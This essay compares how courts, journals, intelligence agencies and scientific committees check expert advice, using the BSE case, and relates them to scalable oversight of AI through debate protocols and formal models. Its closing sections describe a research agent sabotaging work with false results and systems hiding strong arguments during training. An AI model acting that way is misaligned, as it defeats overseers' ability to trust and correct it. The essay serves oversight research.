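# Human institutions for checking expert advice that cannot be verified directly, and what they teach about overseeing AI advisers

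## The problem of advice that cannot be checked, and four ways of handling it

Courts, journals, intelligence agencies and governments regularly act on expert advice that they cannot check. A juror hears two pathologists disagree about a cause of death; a minister reads that a food is safe to sell. In such cases the decision-maker cannot verify the advice directly, that is, confirm it by their own test, calculation or observation, without trusting the adviser. To compensate, these institutions have built procedures such as cross-examination, anonymous review and standing committees of scientists. AI developers now face a version of the same problem, since people rely on AI systems for analysis that they could not have produced themselves and cannot easily judge.

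Britain's handling of "mad cow disease" is a well-documented example. Vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal brain disease of cattle, in 1986. Two years later the government asked a small panel led by the Oxford zoologist Richard Southwood what the disease meant for people. On 4 April 1989 Donald Thompson, a junior agriculture minister, told Parliament that the Southwood report had concluded it was "most unlikely" that BSE would have any implications for human health (Hansard, 1989).

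Thompson could not repeat the analysis, and the scientists themselves had little evidence. The reassurance was based on scrapie, a similar disease of sheep that had apparently never harmed people who ate mutton. The European Environment Agency later pointed out that even if BSE had come from scrapie, experiments had already indicated that nobody could predict which species a strain would infect once it had jumped to a new one. Nobody knew which cattle tissues were free of the infection, how much the others carried, or whether a small enough dose was harmless. Any mistake in the advice could take years to emerge, because the human disease takes years to appear. Doctors described the first cases of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, the human illness linked to BSE, in 1996. By 10 February 2025, the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025) had counted 178 deaths from it in the UK, 123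 confirmed and 55 probable.

The panel also made a forecast about cattle, which was tested much sooner. According to Times Higher Education's *'Too secret...too late'*, the government epidemiologist John Wilesmith criticised Southwood's calculation of the epidemic's growth as much too high and said that the epidemic had peaked. The panel adopted Wilesmith's lower figure of no more than 17,000 to 20,000 cases. Southwood later told the public inquiry that the panel did so because Wilesmith was the epidemiologist. Confirmed cases rapidly exceeded the forecast and eventually reached about ten times that number.

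When a decision is due, advice falls into one of three groups. The decision-maker can verify some of it directly with a little effort. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, part of the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute, mentions people who judge AI-written code and cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Often they can run it to find out. The decision-maker cannot verify other advice directly, but later events (outcome feedback) will test it soon enough to be useful, as they tested the cattle forecast. Neither direct verification nor outcome feedback can settle the remaining advice in time, as with the claim about human health.

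Outcomes are also a weaker test of advice than they seem. "Most unlikely" is a statement of probability, and one bad event does not refute it. An adviser who correctly gives each of twenty dangers a 5% chance should expect one of them to happen, so only a run of such judgments shows whether the adviser's probabilities are reliable. Decisions also change the outcomes that would have tested the advice. Britain banned certain cattle offal from human food in November 1989, and nobody can observe how many people would have died without the ban.

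### What a layperson can go on

A decision-maker who cannot judge the claim can still try to judge the people making it. Plato raised the difficulty in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, thinks this is too bleak. In *Experts* (2001), he considers a novice who faces two supposed experts with contradictory views and lacks the time or ability to become an expert too. The novice does not have the experts' reasons for their conclusions but may still have grounds to think that one of them reasons better than the other. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 critique of this line of work, grants that the alternative, settling the disputed issue for oneself, is extremely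 unpromising because training gives the experts such a large head start. Goldman lists five sources of evidence that the novice might use.

The novice can first look at the experts' arguments, but much of any expert argument consists of what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth the novice cannot assess. Nor can the novice judge how strongly these statements support the conclusion. That leaves indirect evidence from the way the exchange goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to answer, the novice may reasonably infer that the first knows more. Goldman allows that speed and fluency are also evidence, but very weak evidence, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can show both without knowing the subject. The inference from rebuttals also depends on having an opponent who would have found a rebuttal if there was one.

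Agreement among other experts looks sturdier, and here Goldman's objection has a precise form. Suppose expert X believes a hypothesis H, and expert Y does too. Y's agreement adds to the novice's evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

For Y's agreement to add evidence, Y must be more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Suppose X endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A novice who starts at even odds should move to 80% on learning that X believes H. If Y is equally good and judges independently, Y's agreement should move the novice to about 94%. If Y merely repeats X, the novice should stay at 80%, even if a hundred more people repeat X too. Agreement from someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. The Southwood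 panel's cattle forecast was close to mere repetition. It was Wilesmith's number under the panel's name, so a minister who heard it from both would have been counting one opinion twice.

Goldman treats credentials, and the ratings that experts give each other, as a further kind of agreement among experts. Those who award a degree certify that the candidate has mastered the methods and facts they consider fundamental. If they are wrong about the fundamentals, they certify people who have learned the same mistakes. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that the mental health professions have many credentials but doubtful expertise. Credentials are also of limited use in choosing between two witnesses in a dispute, because both usually have the degree.

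Interests and biases are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. In that research, 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with pharmaceutical sponsors. The gap is a good reason for caution, but it does not show which individual studies went wrong, and companies may simply sponsor research on their more promising drugs. Often both experts have something to gain. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, such as overstating results to attract funding, because a novice who consults several of its members will hear the same distortion from each.

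Goldman considers past track records perhaps the best of the five sources. A novice can sometimes judge an expert's old answers without sharing the expertise, because a statement that only experts can assess at one time may later be checkable by anybody. Hardly anyone alive in 2000 could have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. An expert who is repeatedly right in this way must know something, and can then vouch for others whose records nobody has tested. However, track records are not always available. A juror cannot leave the courtroom to look up how a witness's earlier opinions turned out. A record also depends on questions whose answers eventually become known, so it is scarcest for the kind of advice that a decision-maker is least able to check in any other way.

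### How four institutions process a claim

A lone novice can use only whatever evidence of these five kinds is already available, but an institution can arrange for more, for example by paying somebody to produce rebuttals or requiring experts to declare who funds them. Four arrangements have been especially influential, and they differ in who sees the evidence, who may object, who decides, and what happens to an expert who is wrong.

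English and American courts usually use an adversarial procedure, in which opposing parties gather and present the evidence and a neutral party decides. Each side hires its own experts, and the sides normally exchange reports before the trial. A judge then rules on whether the jury may hear a given expert. From 1923 to 1993, as Goldman notes, the governing American test was whether the expert's method had gained general acceptance in its field. The Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision of 1993 replaced that test with a looser set of criteria, which still include general acceptance and add peer review, so the judge continues to rely on other experts. At the trial, each expert testifies, the opposing lawyer cross-examines them, and the other side's expert may contradict them. The jury, or the judge if there is no jury, then decides based on what the parties chose to present and the judge admitted.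 An expert who was honestly wrong is seldom punished, because perjury covers only knowing falsehood. The more likely consequence is that a lawyer brings up the error in a later case. Many continental European courts instead use an inquisitorial procedure, in which the neutral party directs the inquiry and commonly appoints the expert.

Journal peer review relies on an editor and a few reviewers, with no opposing party. The editor rejects many manuscripts without review and sends the rest to reviewers, usually two or three unpaid researchers in the same field who are anonymous to the author. The reviewers read the manuscript and may see the underlying data, but they rarely repeat the analysis. They raise objections, the author answers or revises, and the editor decides, often without being a specialist in the exact topic. Everyone else can object only after publication, through letters, critical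 articles or attempts to repeat the work. A serious error can lead to a correction or a retraction, but more often other researchers just stop relying on the paper, and the reviewers who let it through stay anonymous.

An intelligence estimate is a written judgment for political leaders on a question such as whether another state is building a weapon. For an American National Intelligence Estimate, a senior officer sets out the questions and oversees a draft to which several agencies contribute. Analysts at those agencies see secret reports, though sometimes without learning who the source was. Agency representatives then argue over the draft, often line by line, and an agency that still disagrees can record its dissent, traditionally in a footnote. The agency heads approve the final text. The president and other officials decide how to act on the estimate, having seen little of the raw material,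 and outside experts cannot challenge it because they are not allowed to read it. Officials have occasionally used competitive analysis, in which a rival group receives the same files, as in the Team B exercise of 1976. When an estimate fails badly, an official inquiry may follow, but the blame tends to fall on the agencies and seldom on a named analyst.

The government department that wants advice from a scientific committee usually also picks the members and frames the question. Officials supply papers, the members add what they know of the research, and the committee works towards an agreed text. A member who disagrees can argue in the meeting and sometimes attach a minority view, but scientists outside the committee are heard only if it is willing to listen. The minister then decides, at least formally. In the BSE case, two departments instead virtually delegated policy-making to the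 Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee, which advised on the disease after Southwood's panel, according to *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD*, a commentary on the findings of the public inquiry under Lord Phillips. The committee's chair wrote a letter declaring a high degree of confidence in the safety of beef on sale, and the letter became the basis of a press conference. In a Commons debate in Hansard (2001), a speaker complained that officials had tended to treat dissenting scientists with derision. Committee members who turn out to be wrong generally go back to their university posts, while the minister answers to Parliament.

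### When the adviser is an AI system

AI researchers became interested in these institutions because of a problem in training. Developers shape a model's behaviour partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more frequent. This works only while the raters can tell good answers from bad. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike observes that AI progress lets models do harder tasks but doesn't make humans able to reliably evaluate harder tasks. Leike expects the method to start failing on tasks that are too hard for the raters to evaluate. A wrong but persuasive answer would then earn the same reward as a right one.

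Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that their human supervisors cannot judge unaided. UK AISI describes the idea as reducing harder problems to easier ones that people can judge reliably. For example, a rater might get help from another AI system or judge an argument between two. The institute assumes that the model has more knowledge than the raters and any AI assistants they have, and that the quality of an answer is knowable in principle even when nobody can see it immediately. The raters are in much the same position as a minister advised by a scientific panel. The institute makes a similar comparison, describing representative democracy as a special case of the weak supervising the strong.

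Advice is harder to check in some kinds of work than in others. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, an essay on handing safety research over to AI, contrasts tasks where a rising number measures success with conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. The essay calls this method comparatively underpowered. It suggests automating experimental research first and using the results to improve the ways of evaluating the rest. Whether that works depends on how well methods tested on checkable questions carry over to uncheckable ones.

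The oversight method closest to a courtroom is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers, or one criticises the other's answer, before a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives an early account. Two systems each propose an answer to a question and take turns to argue, then a person reads the transcript and picks the side that gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other's loss, so developers can train the systems on this game much as they train systems to play Go. In the paper's example, one system proposes Alaska for a holiday and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks, and the first has no answer and loses. The traveller does not need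 to know anything about passport offices, because an opponent who knew that the two-week figure was false would have had a strong reason to say so.

A debate transcript follows only one of many possible lines of argument, but if the systems are good at predicting which lines win, their choice of this one is evidence that the others would have ended the same way. Irving and Askell hope that the best strategy in such a game is to give true and useful answers, a hypothesis that later work has examined with formal models and experiments. Much depends on the judge. A strong judge can follow reasoning they could not have invented, and can check it for consistency and against known facts, but a judge who welcomes whatever confirms a prejudice may reward the debater who appeals to it. Irving and Askell therefore suspect, though they call this an intuition, that debate amplifies a judge's strengths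 and weaknesses and works only above some threshold of ability. They proposed testing this with experiments in which people play all the parts, without machine learning. Courts have put opposed arguments before lay judges for centuries, which is a large part of why they interest researchers in this field.

To find out what the opposition contributes, experimenters compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI system argues unopposed for an answer that may be wrong. The judge must decide whether to accept the answer after hearing only the consultant's case. Consultancy is closer than debate to how most people use an AI adviser and to how Thompson received the Southwood report.

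Alignment researchers also draw on the history of science, where people have repeatedly arrived at truths that nobody could verify at first. They did so in at least four ways, each with a rough counterpart in AI training. The simplest uses outcome signals, such as whether an idea solves a practical problem or predicts the result of an experiment. Developers can likewise reward a model for results. The second is peer review, which corresponds to training a model to win a grader's approval. Debate is included here because the debaters are also trying to win over a judge. The third is good-faith work, in which people who care about a problem spend years on it and share what they find, including their failures. The counterpart is to let a model reason at length and then train it on what that reasoning produced. The fourth is markets, which can pay people for being right before the proof comes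 in, since investors can back an idea they expect to work. Developers could similarly train models to forecast, and reward ideas that shift the forecasts.

Peer review attracts the most doubt of the four routes. It works fairly well where checking is easy, as in mathematics, although authors can still inflate the importance of a result. In other fields, researchers can win a reviewer's approval by running analyses until one looks interesting, and the failure of many published findings to replicate suggests that whole disciplines have done this. Doubters hold that most scientific progress comes from good faith and that formal checks get too much of the credit. They may be right about science, but this helps little with AI, because the system's good faith is one of the things its overseers are trying to establish. Outcome signals reward people for making discoveries but not for disclosing them.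 They may still be what keeps participants in the other routes honest. If participants are rewarded only through each other's judgments, they can settle on a shared convention that has nothing to do with the truth. It is a reasonable conjecture, but still only a conjecture, that even a small supply of testable claims would break up that convention.

### Five conditions

Courts, journals, agencies and committees rely on assumptions that they rarely state, and five of these matter most when the adviser is an AI system. One is that the checkers are independent, in Goldman's sense of being more likely to agree with a right answer than with a wrong one. Reviewers from the same school of thought may not be independent, nor may two copies of one model. When checkers have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to go wrong on the same cases, adding more of them helps less. Another assumption is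 that the parties have opposed interests, so that somebody gains by exposing a mistake. Trials are designed to include such a person, but a paper's reviewers gain little from reading it carefully. A third is that objectors have access to the evidence. Without it they achieve little, because someone who has seen only the adviser's summary can challenge little beyond its wording.

Another condition is penalties for error. In all four institutions these are lighter than an outsider might expect, at least for honest mistakes. They mostly affect reputation, so they depend on the adviser having a career to protect. The last condition is outcome feedback. It often comes too late for the decision at hand, as it did with BSE, but the next decision-maker can still learn from it which advisers to trust and whether the other four conditions are helping. This requires someone to record what the advisers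 said and check it once the answer is known.

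## Formal models of when hearing both sides reveals the truth

Economists study self-interested advice with models called disclosure games. A sender, such as a litigant or a drug company, has evidence that would help a receiver make a decision. The sender wants a particular decision whether or not the evidence supports it, and can hide the evidence but cannot forge it. The receiver knows this and can draw conclusions from what the sender leaves out.

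People can learn from what an informed party chooses not to disclose. Suppose a laboratory has graded a seller's product from 1 to 10, and the seller can either show buyers the certificate or keep quiet. A seller with a 10 will show it. Buyers can then infer that a silent seller has a 9 at best, so a seller with a 9 does better by showing the certificate too. The same reasoning applies to each lower grade until only a seller with a 1 has no reason to disclose it. The economists Hagenbach and Saucet explain that this process, called unravelling, lets uninformed people learn everything as long as they read incomplete disclosure with scepticism.

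The argument fails if buyers do not know whether the seller has a certificate. A seller with a 2 can then keep quiet and pass for one who never had the product tested. Receivers should be more sceptical the more evidence they expect a sender to have, so a regulator should be more sceptical of a file with little evidence from a large company than of the same file from a small one. Rappoport (2025), in *Evidence and skepticism in verifiable disclosure games*, works out when one set of expectations justifies more scepticism than another. Outsiders find it hard to judge how sceptical to be because they often do not know what an expert could have looked into.

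*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) uses disclosure games to examine the conventional wisdom that competition between interested parties brings out all the relevant information. A decision-maker who understands the parties' motives and knows what evidence to expect may not need competition, because scepticism towards a single party can be enough. If the decision-maker takes statements at face value or doesn't know what might be missing, competition does not generally solve the problem. For example, two manufacturers of the same food additive compete for customers, but neither will volunteer evidence that the additive is harmful.

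Competition does help such a decision-maker if the parties' interests are opposed enough. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) summarises the condition as a requirement that, whatever the truth is, one of the parties wants the decision-maker to know it. If one party hides something, another then gains by revealing it.

### A worked example

A small calculation separates the effect of scepticism from that of opposition. In it, a claim is true with probability 0.5. Anyone who investigates the claim has a 0.6 chance of finding proof if it is true, or disproof if it is false, and otherwise finds nothing. A proponent, who wants the judge to approve the claim, discloses only proof, while an opponent, who wants it rejected, discloses only disproof.

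When only a proponent argues, a sceptical judge, who approves only on proof, never approves a false claim but rejects a true one whenever the proponent's search fails. Claims are true with probability 0.5 and searches fail with probability 0.4, so this judge errs with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A credulous judge approves unless somebody produces disproof. The proponent never does, so this judge approves every claim and is wrong half the time. If an opponent also takes part, the credulous judge approves a false claim only when the opponent's search fails, and the probability of error falls to 0.2. The opponent doesn't help the sceptical judge, who already rejects every false claim.

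If two neutral searchers who disclose whatever they find replace the advocates, the judge has to guess only when both searchers fail. If they search independently, both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Half the guesses are wrong, so the error is 0.08. If they always fail on the same cases, the second searcher adds nothing and the error is 0.2.

| Who searches | Judge's default | True claims rejected | False claims approved | Overall error |
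|---|---|---|---|---|
| One proponent | Reject | 40% | 0% | 0.20 |
| One proponent | Approve | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| Proponent and opponent | Reject | 40% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Proponent and opponent | Approve | 0% | 40% | 0.20 |
| Two proponents, independent | Reject | 16% | 0% | 0.08 |
| Two neutral searchers, independent | Reject | 16% | 0% | 0.08 |
| Two neutral searchers, failing together | Reject | 40% | 0% | 0.20 |

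As the row with two proponents shows, a sceptical judge does better with two people arguing for the claim than with one on each side, because both look for evidence in its favour, the only thing that would change the sceptic's mind. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite a similar result by Bhattacharya and Mukherjee, that a receiver can sometimes do best with advisers who share the same extreme preference. However, in this example, having one person on each side protects against the judge's own credulity. The error is then 0.2 with either judge, whereas two proponents before a credulous judge would bring it back to 0.5.

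The numbers depend on the generous assumptions that the evidence is decisive and nobody can fake it, that the judge understands it immediately, that everyone searches equally well, that searching uses no resources, and that the two kinds of mistake count equally. The numbers also depend heavily on whether several searchers fail independently, which researchers have measured for AI systems.

### Who has to prove what

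The judge's default in the table corresponds to what lawyers call the burden of proof. Shin (1998), in *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration*, argues that the main advantage of adversarial procedure is the freedom to choose this default. Shin compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone, and assumes that the lone investigator is on average as well informed as the parties. The adversarial procedure is still strictly better, because the arbitrator can learn something from a contest that looks inconclusive.

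In a variant of the worked example, the proponent finds decisive evidence for a true claim with probability 0.8, and the opponent finds it against a false claim with probability 0.4. Both sides are then silent 20% of the time if the claim is true and 60% of the time if it is false. Silence therefore makes the claim three times as likely to be false as true, and a judge who rejects it has an overall error of 0.1. A single neutral investigator with a success rate of 0.6, the average of the two, has an error of 0.2, because a failed search is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. But the judge needs to know which party is better placed to find evidence. A judge who puts the burden of proof on the opponent instead, and so accepts the claim when both sides are silent, has an error of 0.3.

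This comparison is somewhat unfair to the investigator because, as Gentzkow and Kamenica note, Shin's two advocates get two independent looks at the evidence while the investigator gets one. If two neutral investigators have the same success rates as the advocates, 0.8 and 0.4, the error in the example falls to 0.06.

Other models give more mixed results. In *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, Kobayashi and Froeb (2000) compare an adversarial court, which decides by the difference between the two sides' most favourable pieces of evidence, with an inquisitor, who averages a sample, and find that neither is always better. Demougin and Deffains, in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, find that adversarial procedure always achieves a given level of justice at a lower social cost. But a poor defendant cannot pay for much investigation,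 and the inquisitorial procedure may be better overall because the state controls the whole budget.

### Why advocates may search harder

So far, the chance of finding evidence has been fixed, but in practice it depends on how hard people look. The burden of proof also determines which side has a reason to search. A proponent has none when facing the credulous judge, who approves without proof, and neither does an opponent facing the sceptical judge, who rejects without it.

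In a 1999 model by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, which Gentzkow and Kamenica outline, an employer hires people to gather information that takes effort to find. The employer cannot observe that effort and can base pay only on the final decision. Under these conditions, two advocates with opposed interests serve the employer better than one unbiased investigator, because they either produce more information or cost less.

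For example, a ministry might ask one official to look for reasons to expand a dam and reasons to demolish it. The ministry could pay a bonus whenever it decides to do either, since an idle official would not have found grounds for a change. But if the official finds equally strong reasons on both sides, they cancel out, the ministry leaves the dam alone and the official gets no bonus. After finding one good reason, the official would therefore do better to stop looking, or even to hide a reason on the other side. Two advocates do not have this conflict, because each wants to find reasons for only one side.

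The argument requires an employer who can commit to paying for outcomes. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) drops this assumption in its own model. A minister can rarely pay scientists this way, but an AI developer can use reinforcement learning to reward an AI adviser according to results.

The worked example shows roughly how much effort matters. Suppose the advocates keep their 0.6 chance of success because they want to win, while the two neutral searchers, on fixed salaries, try less hard. If the neutral searches are independent, the pair has a lower error than the advocates as long as each searcher's chance of success stays above about 0.37. If the neutral searchers always fail together, any drop below 0.6 makes them worse than the advocates.

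*Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures with Information Acquisition* (Kim 2014) finds that advocates put in more effort, but that which procedure is more accurate depends on the circumstances. *Centralized versus Decentralized Institutions for Expert Testimony* (Kim 2017) finds that, for the same amount of advice, a judge decides more accurately with the court's own expert than with the litigants' experts, but that a litigant may pay for advice the judge would consider too expensive. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik 2007) considers a decision-maker with only one adviser. An adviser who disagrees more with the decision-maker searches harder but discloses less of what they find. The decision-maker still does best to choose someone with at least some difference of opinion.

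### Access to the other side's evidence

Rivalry can even reduce what people learn if each party can disclose facts only about itself. Gentzkow and Kamenica imagine two companies, each with a drug that is highly effective for a random 20% of patients. Each company can either publish a test that lets every patient find out whether its drug will be highly effective for them, or publish nothing. Half the patients always buy the drug that looks better. The other half buy it only if they think it has more than a 50% chance of being highly effective for them.

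If neither company publishes, each sells to 25% of all patients. If both publish, each sells to 34%. A company that publishes alone sells to only 20%, while its silent rival sells to 40%. This is because most patients learn that the tested drug is no good for them, and those who always buy something switch to the other. Each company therefore does better by staying silent, whatever the other does. Both stay silent and patients learn nothing, although a cartel of the two companies would publish both tests.

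If the companies could also test each other's drugs, each would gain by publishing the results for its rival's drug. Full disclosure would then be an equilibrium, meaning that neither company could do better by changing its policy alone. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove more generally that competition is guaranteed to be no less informative than collusion, whatever the parties want, only if each party could supply by itself any extra information that all of them could supply together. The theorem does not account for the cost of producing information, and it assumes that nobody can obscure an opponent's findings with useless messages.

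### Cross-examination and the right to reply

Cross-examination lets a party with no evidence of its own attack the other side's evidence. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, examine whether it improves decisions. In their model, a plaintiff and a defendant each spend money looking for evidence. There is always one piece to find, which in their numerical example favours the correct side 70% of the time. In half of all cases there is also a second piece, which is conclusive. The plaintiff bears the burden of proof. A plaintiff who finds a favourable first piece and an unfavourable second one will disclose only the first, and the court cannot tell whether a second piece exists.

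A defendant who has found the damning piece of evidence produces it and wins. Otherwise, the defendant's lawyer cross-examines the plaintiff to suggest that the plaintiff is hiding something. The plaintiff's answers are informative but imperfect, so some honest plaintiffs do badly. The lawyer wants as many plaintiffs as possible to fail, honest or not, and so makes the questioning as harsh as possible without making failure too weak as evidence to sway the court. In the example, 85% of the plaintiffs who are hiding something fail, but so do 44% of the honest ones.

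Such questioning does not reduce the court's total number of errors. When a plaintiff fails, the court thinks the two sides are equally likely to be right, so it would be wrong equally often whichever side it ruled for. The questioning only replaces some errors in the plaintiff's favour with as many in the defendant's favour.

The harm comes from both parties searching less for evidence before the trial. The defendant can use cross-examination as a substitute for finding the missing evidence, and the plaintiff now wins less often with good evidence. In the example, the defendant's chance of finding the evidence drops from 50% to 31% and the plaintiff's from 86% to 79%. The share of correct decisions falls from 76.8% to 73.7%.

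Re-examination lets the plaintiff's own lawyer ask further questions after cross-examination. A skilled cross-examiner avoids the question that would let a witness explain an awkward answer, but the re-examiner can ask it. Knowing this, the cross-examiner chooses questions that better separate honest plaintiffs from dishonest ones. The failure rate falls to 5% for honest plaintiffs, but also to 55% for dishonest ones. Both parties search harder than under cross-examination alone, and 77.4% of decisions are correct.

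This is barely better than having no examination, and the advantage isn't guaranteed. When Fluet and Lanzi change their assumption about what questioning can reveal, cross-examination with re-examination gives 76.0%, and cross-examination alone gives 71.7%. They conclude that a court should either allow no examination or combine cross-examination with a right of re-examination or some substitute, such as questions from the judge. The percentages come from an invented example, so they are weak evidence of the size of the effect in real courts. The mechanism is more useful because it applies wherever a critic can win by casting doubt and the other side has no chance to answer.

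### What debate can prove in principle

AI developers can write the rules of a debate and decide what to reward, so researchers have tried to prove which rules make honesty the winning strategy. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the first result. It replaces the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge can answer some questions alone, and more if somebody supplies a solution to check, such as a completed Sudoku. If an opponent can raise objections, the judge can also determine whether any proposal survives all of them. Further rounds of replies let it answer still more questions.

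If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. The class includes finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns, and counting a vast collection of objects that are easy to recognise one at a time.

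Irving and colleagues illustrate the method with prime numbers. In a small example, Alice says there are seven primes below 16, when there are six. She has to split her total, and says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob knows the second figure is wrong and challenges it. Alice then says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob challenges the second figure again, and after two more splits Alice has to maintain that 15 is prime. The judge has only had to do some addition and check one number. Each doubling of the range adds only one split, so a hundred splits would settle a dispute about how many primes there are below 2^100.

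*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that a judge needs only a logarithmic number of steps to decide any question that debate can decide, so doubling the length of the question adds a roughly constant number of steps. Like the 2018 theorem, this result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

Irving and colleagues describe their complexity results only as analogies. Their hopes for real debates depend on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which they regard as a question for experiments. They also point out that debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin. Like a disclosure game, debate must therefore start with some evidence that the parties can hide but cannot forge.

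### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which of Alice's numbers was false, but an honest debater often would not. For example, suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is actually the product of two secret primes. Bob can show that it is not prime with a quick calculation called the Miller–Rabin test, but no known method can find its factors efficiently on an ordinary computer. Alice divides all the possible factors into ten ranges and says of each one that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but not which. If he challenges the wrong one, Alice defends a true statement and wins.

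In the obfuscated arguments problem, a dishonest debater can build an argument with a flaw that neither side can locate, even when both know it exists. If the question is whether a number is prime, the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test, but most subjects have no equivalent. The problem also appeared in experiments with human debaters.

One solution is to require the debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that a person could judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) describes a protocol with this requirement in which an honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even against a dishonest opponent who takes exponentially many. But for a large computer program, the requirement would mean documenting every part of the code so thoroughly that the documentation already answered any plausible criticism.

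*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shortcuts but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, still divides her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, now only states how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to pick out a false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, says whether his estimate is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down further. The process repeats until a single small claim is left for a person to judge. Alice's reward is larger the further Bob's probabilities are from the truth, but only if she named the right direction.

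Suppose exactly one of Alice's ten statements is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that one is false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one, which is enough to reject her conclusion. To beat him, Alice would have to find a probability that is badly wrong, and she can't because she doesn't know where the flaw is either. The protocol in effect moves the burden of proof from the critic to the person making the argument.

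The drawback is that Bob can also cast doubt on a sound argument by giving low probabilities to many of its subclaims. Alice can be sure of winning with a true claim only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts do not add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, suppose that each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most

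ρ × ε,

even when the errors tend to occur together. If two thirds of the studies of a drug show that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A 5% chance of error in each study then implies at most a 20% chance that the majority is wrong. If only 50 studies out of 99 show that it works, ρ is 50, because a single mistake would reverse the majority, and the same 5% guarantees nothing. A chain of twenty steps that must all be correct has ρ = 20.

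Alice must also be able to answer any subclaim that might come up. If she has no stable argument of this kind, the protocol rejects her claim even if it is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer kind of error. They also show that Bob can challenge Alice effectively with computing power comparable to hers, but the computation he needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each step, so that number has to stay small. In a version of the paper dated July 2026, they acknowledge that the main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error, caused by how the preprint defined stability. Three of them found and fixed it.

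*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer, simpler protocol. Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim for closer examination. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, but fewer than half do. She must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can therefore pick at random from the papers she cites as support, without knowing where the flaw is, and have at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one she is wrong about.

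His chance shrinks as the argument gets deeper. With five levels it is 1 in 1,024 per debate, so the debaters would need thousands of repetitions, still far fewer than the roughly 9.5 billion judgments needed to check every subclaim if there were 99 at every level. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best strategy can depend on Alice's in complicated ways, and the guarantee against false claims holds only on average over many questions. Under the newer rules, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does.

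Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as a black box, asking people questions but assuming nothing about the pattern of their answers. For a chain of twenty necessary steps, such a protocol can do no better than check essentially all of them. Redundancy is what reduces the checking needed, as when many studies support the same conclusion and a few could be wrong without changing it.

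### What else would have to be true

A theorem about debate would be only one part of an argument that a particular AI system is safe. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written at Britain's AI Security Institute, sets out the rest. A safety case is the reasoning and evidence for believing a system is safe to use for a particular purpose. This one concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time and sends back something like a research paper.

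The case depends on four claims: that training has taught the system to play the debate game well, that a system playing well gives mostly correct answers, that its error rate will not change much once it is in use, and that the remaining errors cannot add up to a disaster. Continued training is supposed to keep the error rate stable. The last claim restricts the method to low-stakes settings, where a few bad answers do limited damage.

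Debaters learn to play well only if they try the strategies that would win. A system could avoid certain strong arguments during training so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for detecting it but no reliable method, which they call a major gap. To handle obfuscated arguments, they rely on prover-estimator debate, which they describe as forthcoming. That method depends on the stability assumption, and they leave blank the space for evidence that real research questions satisfy it.

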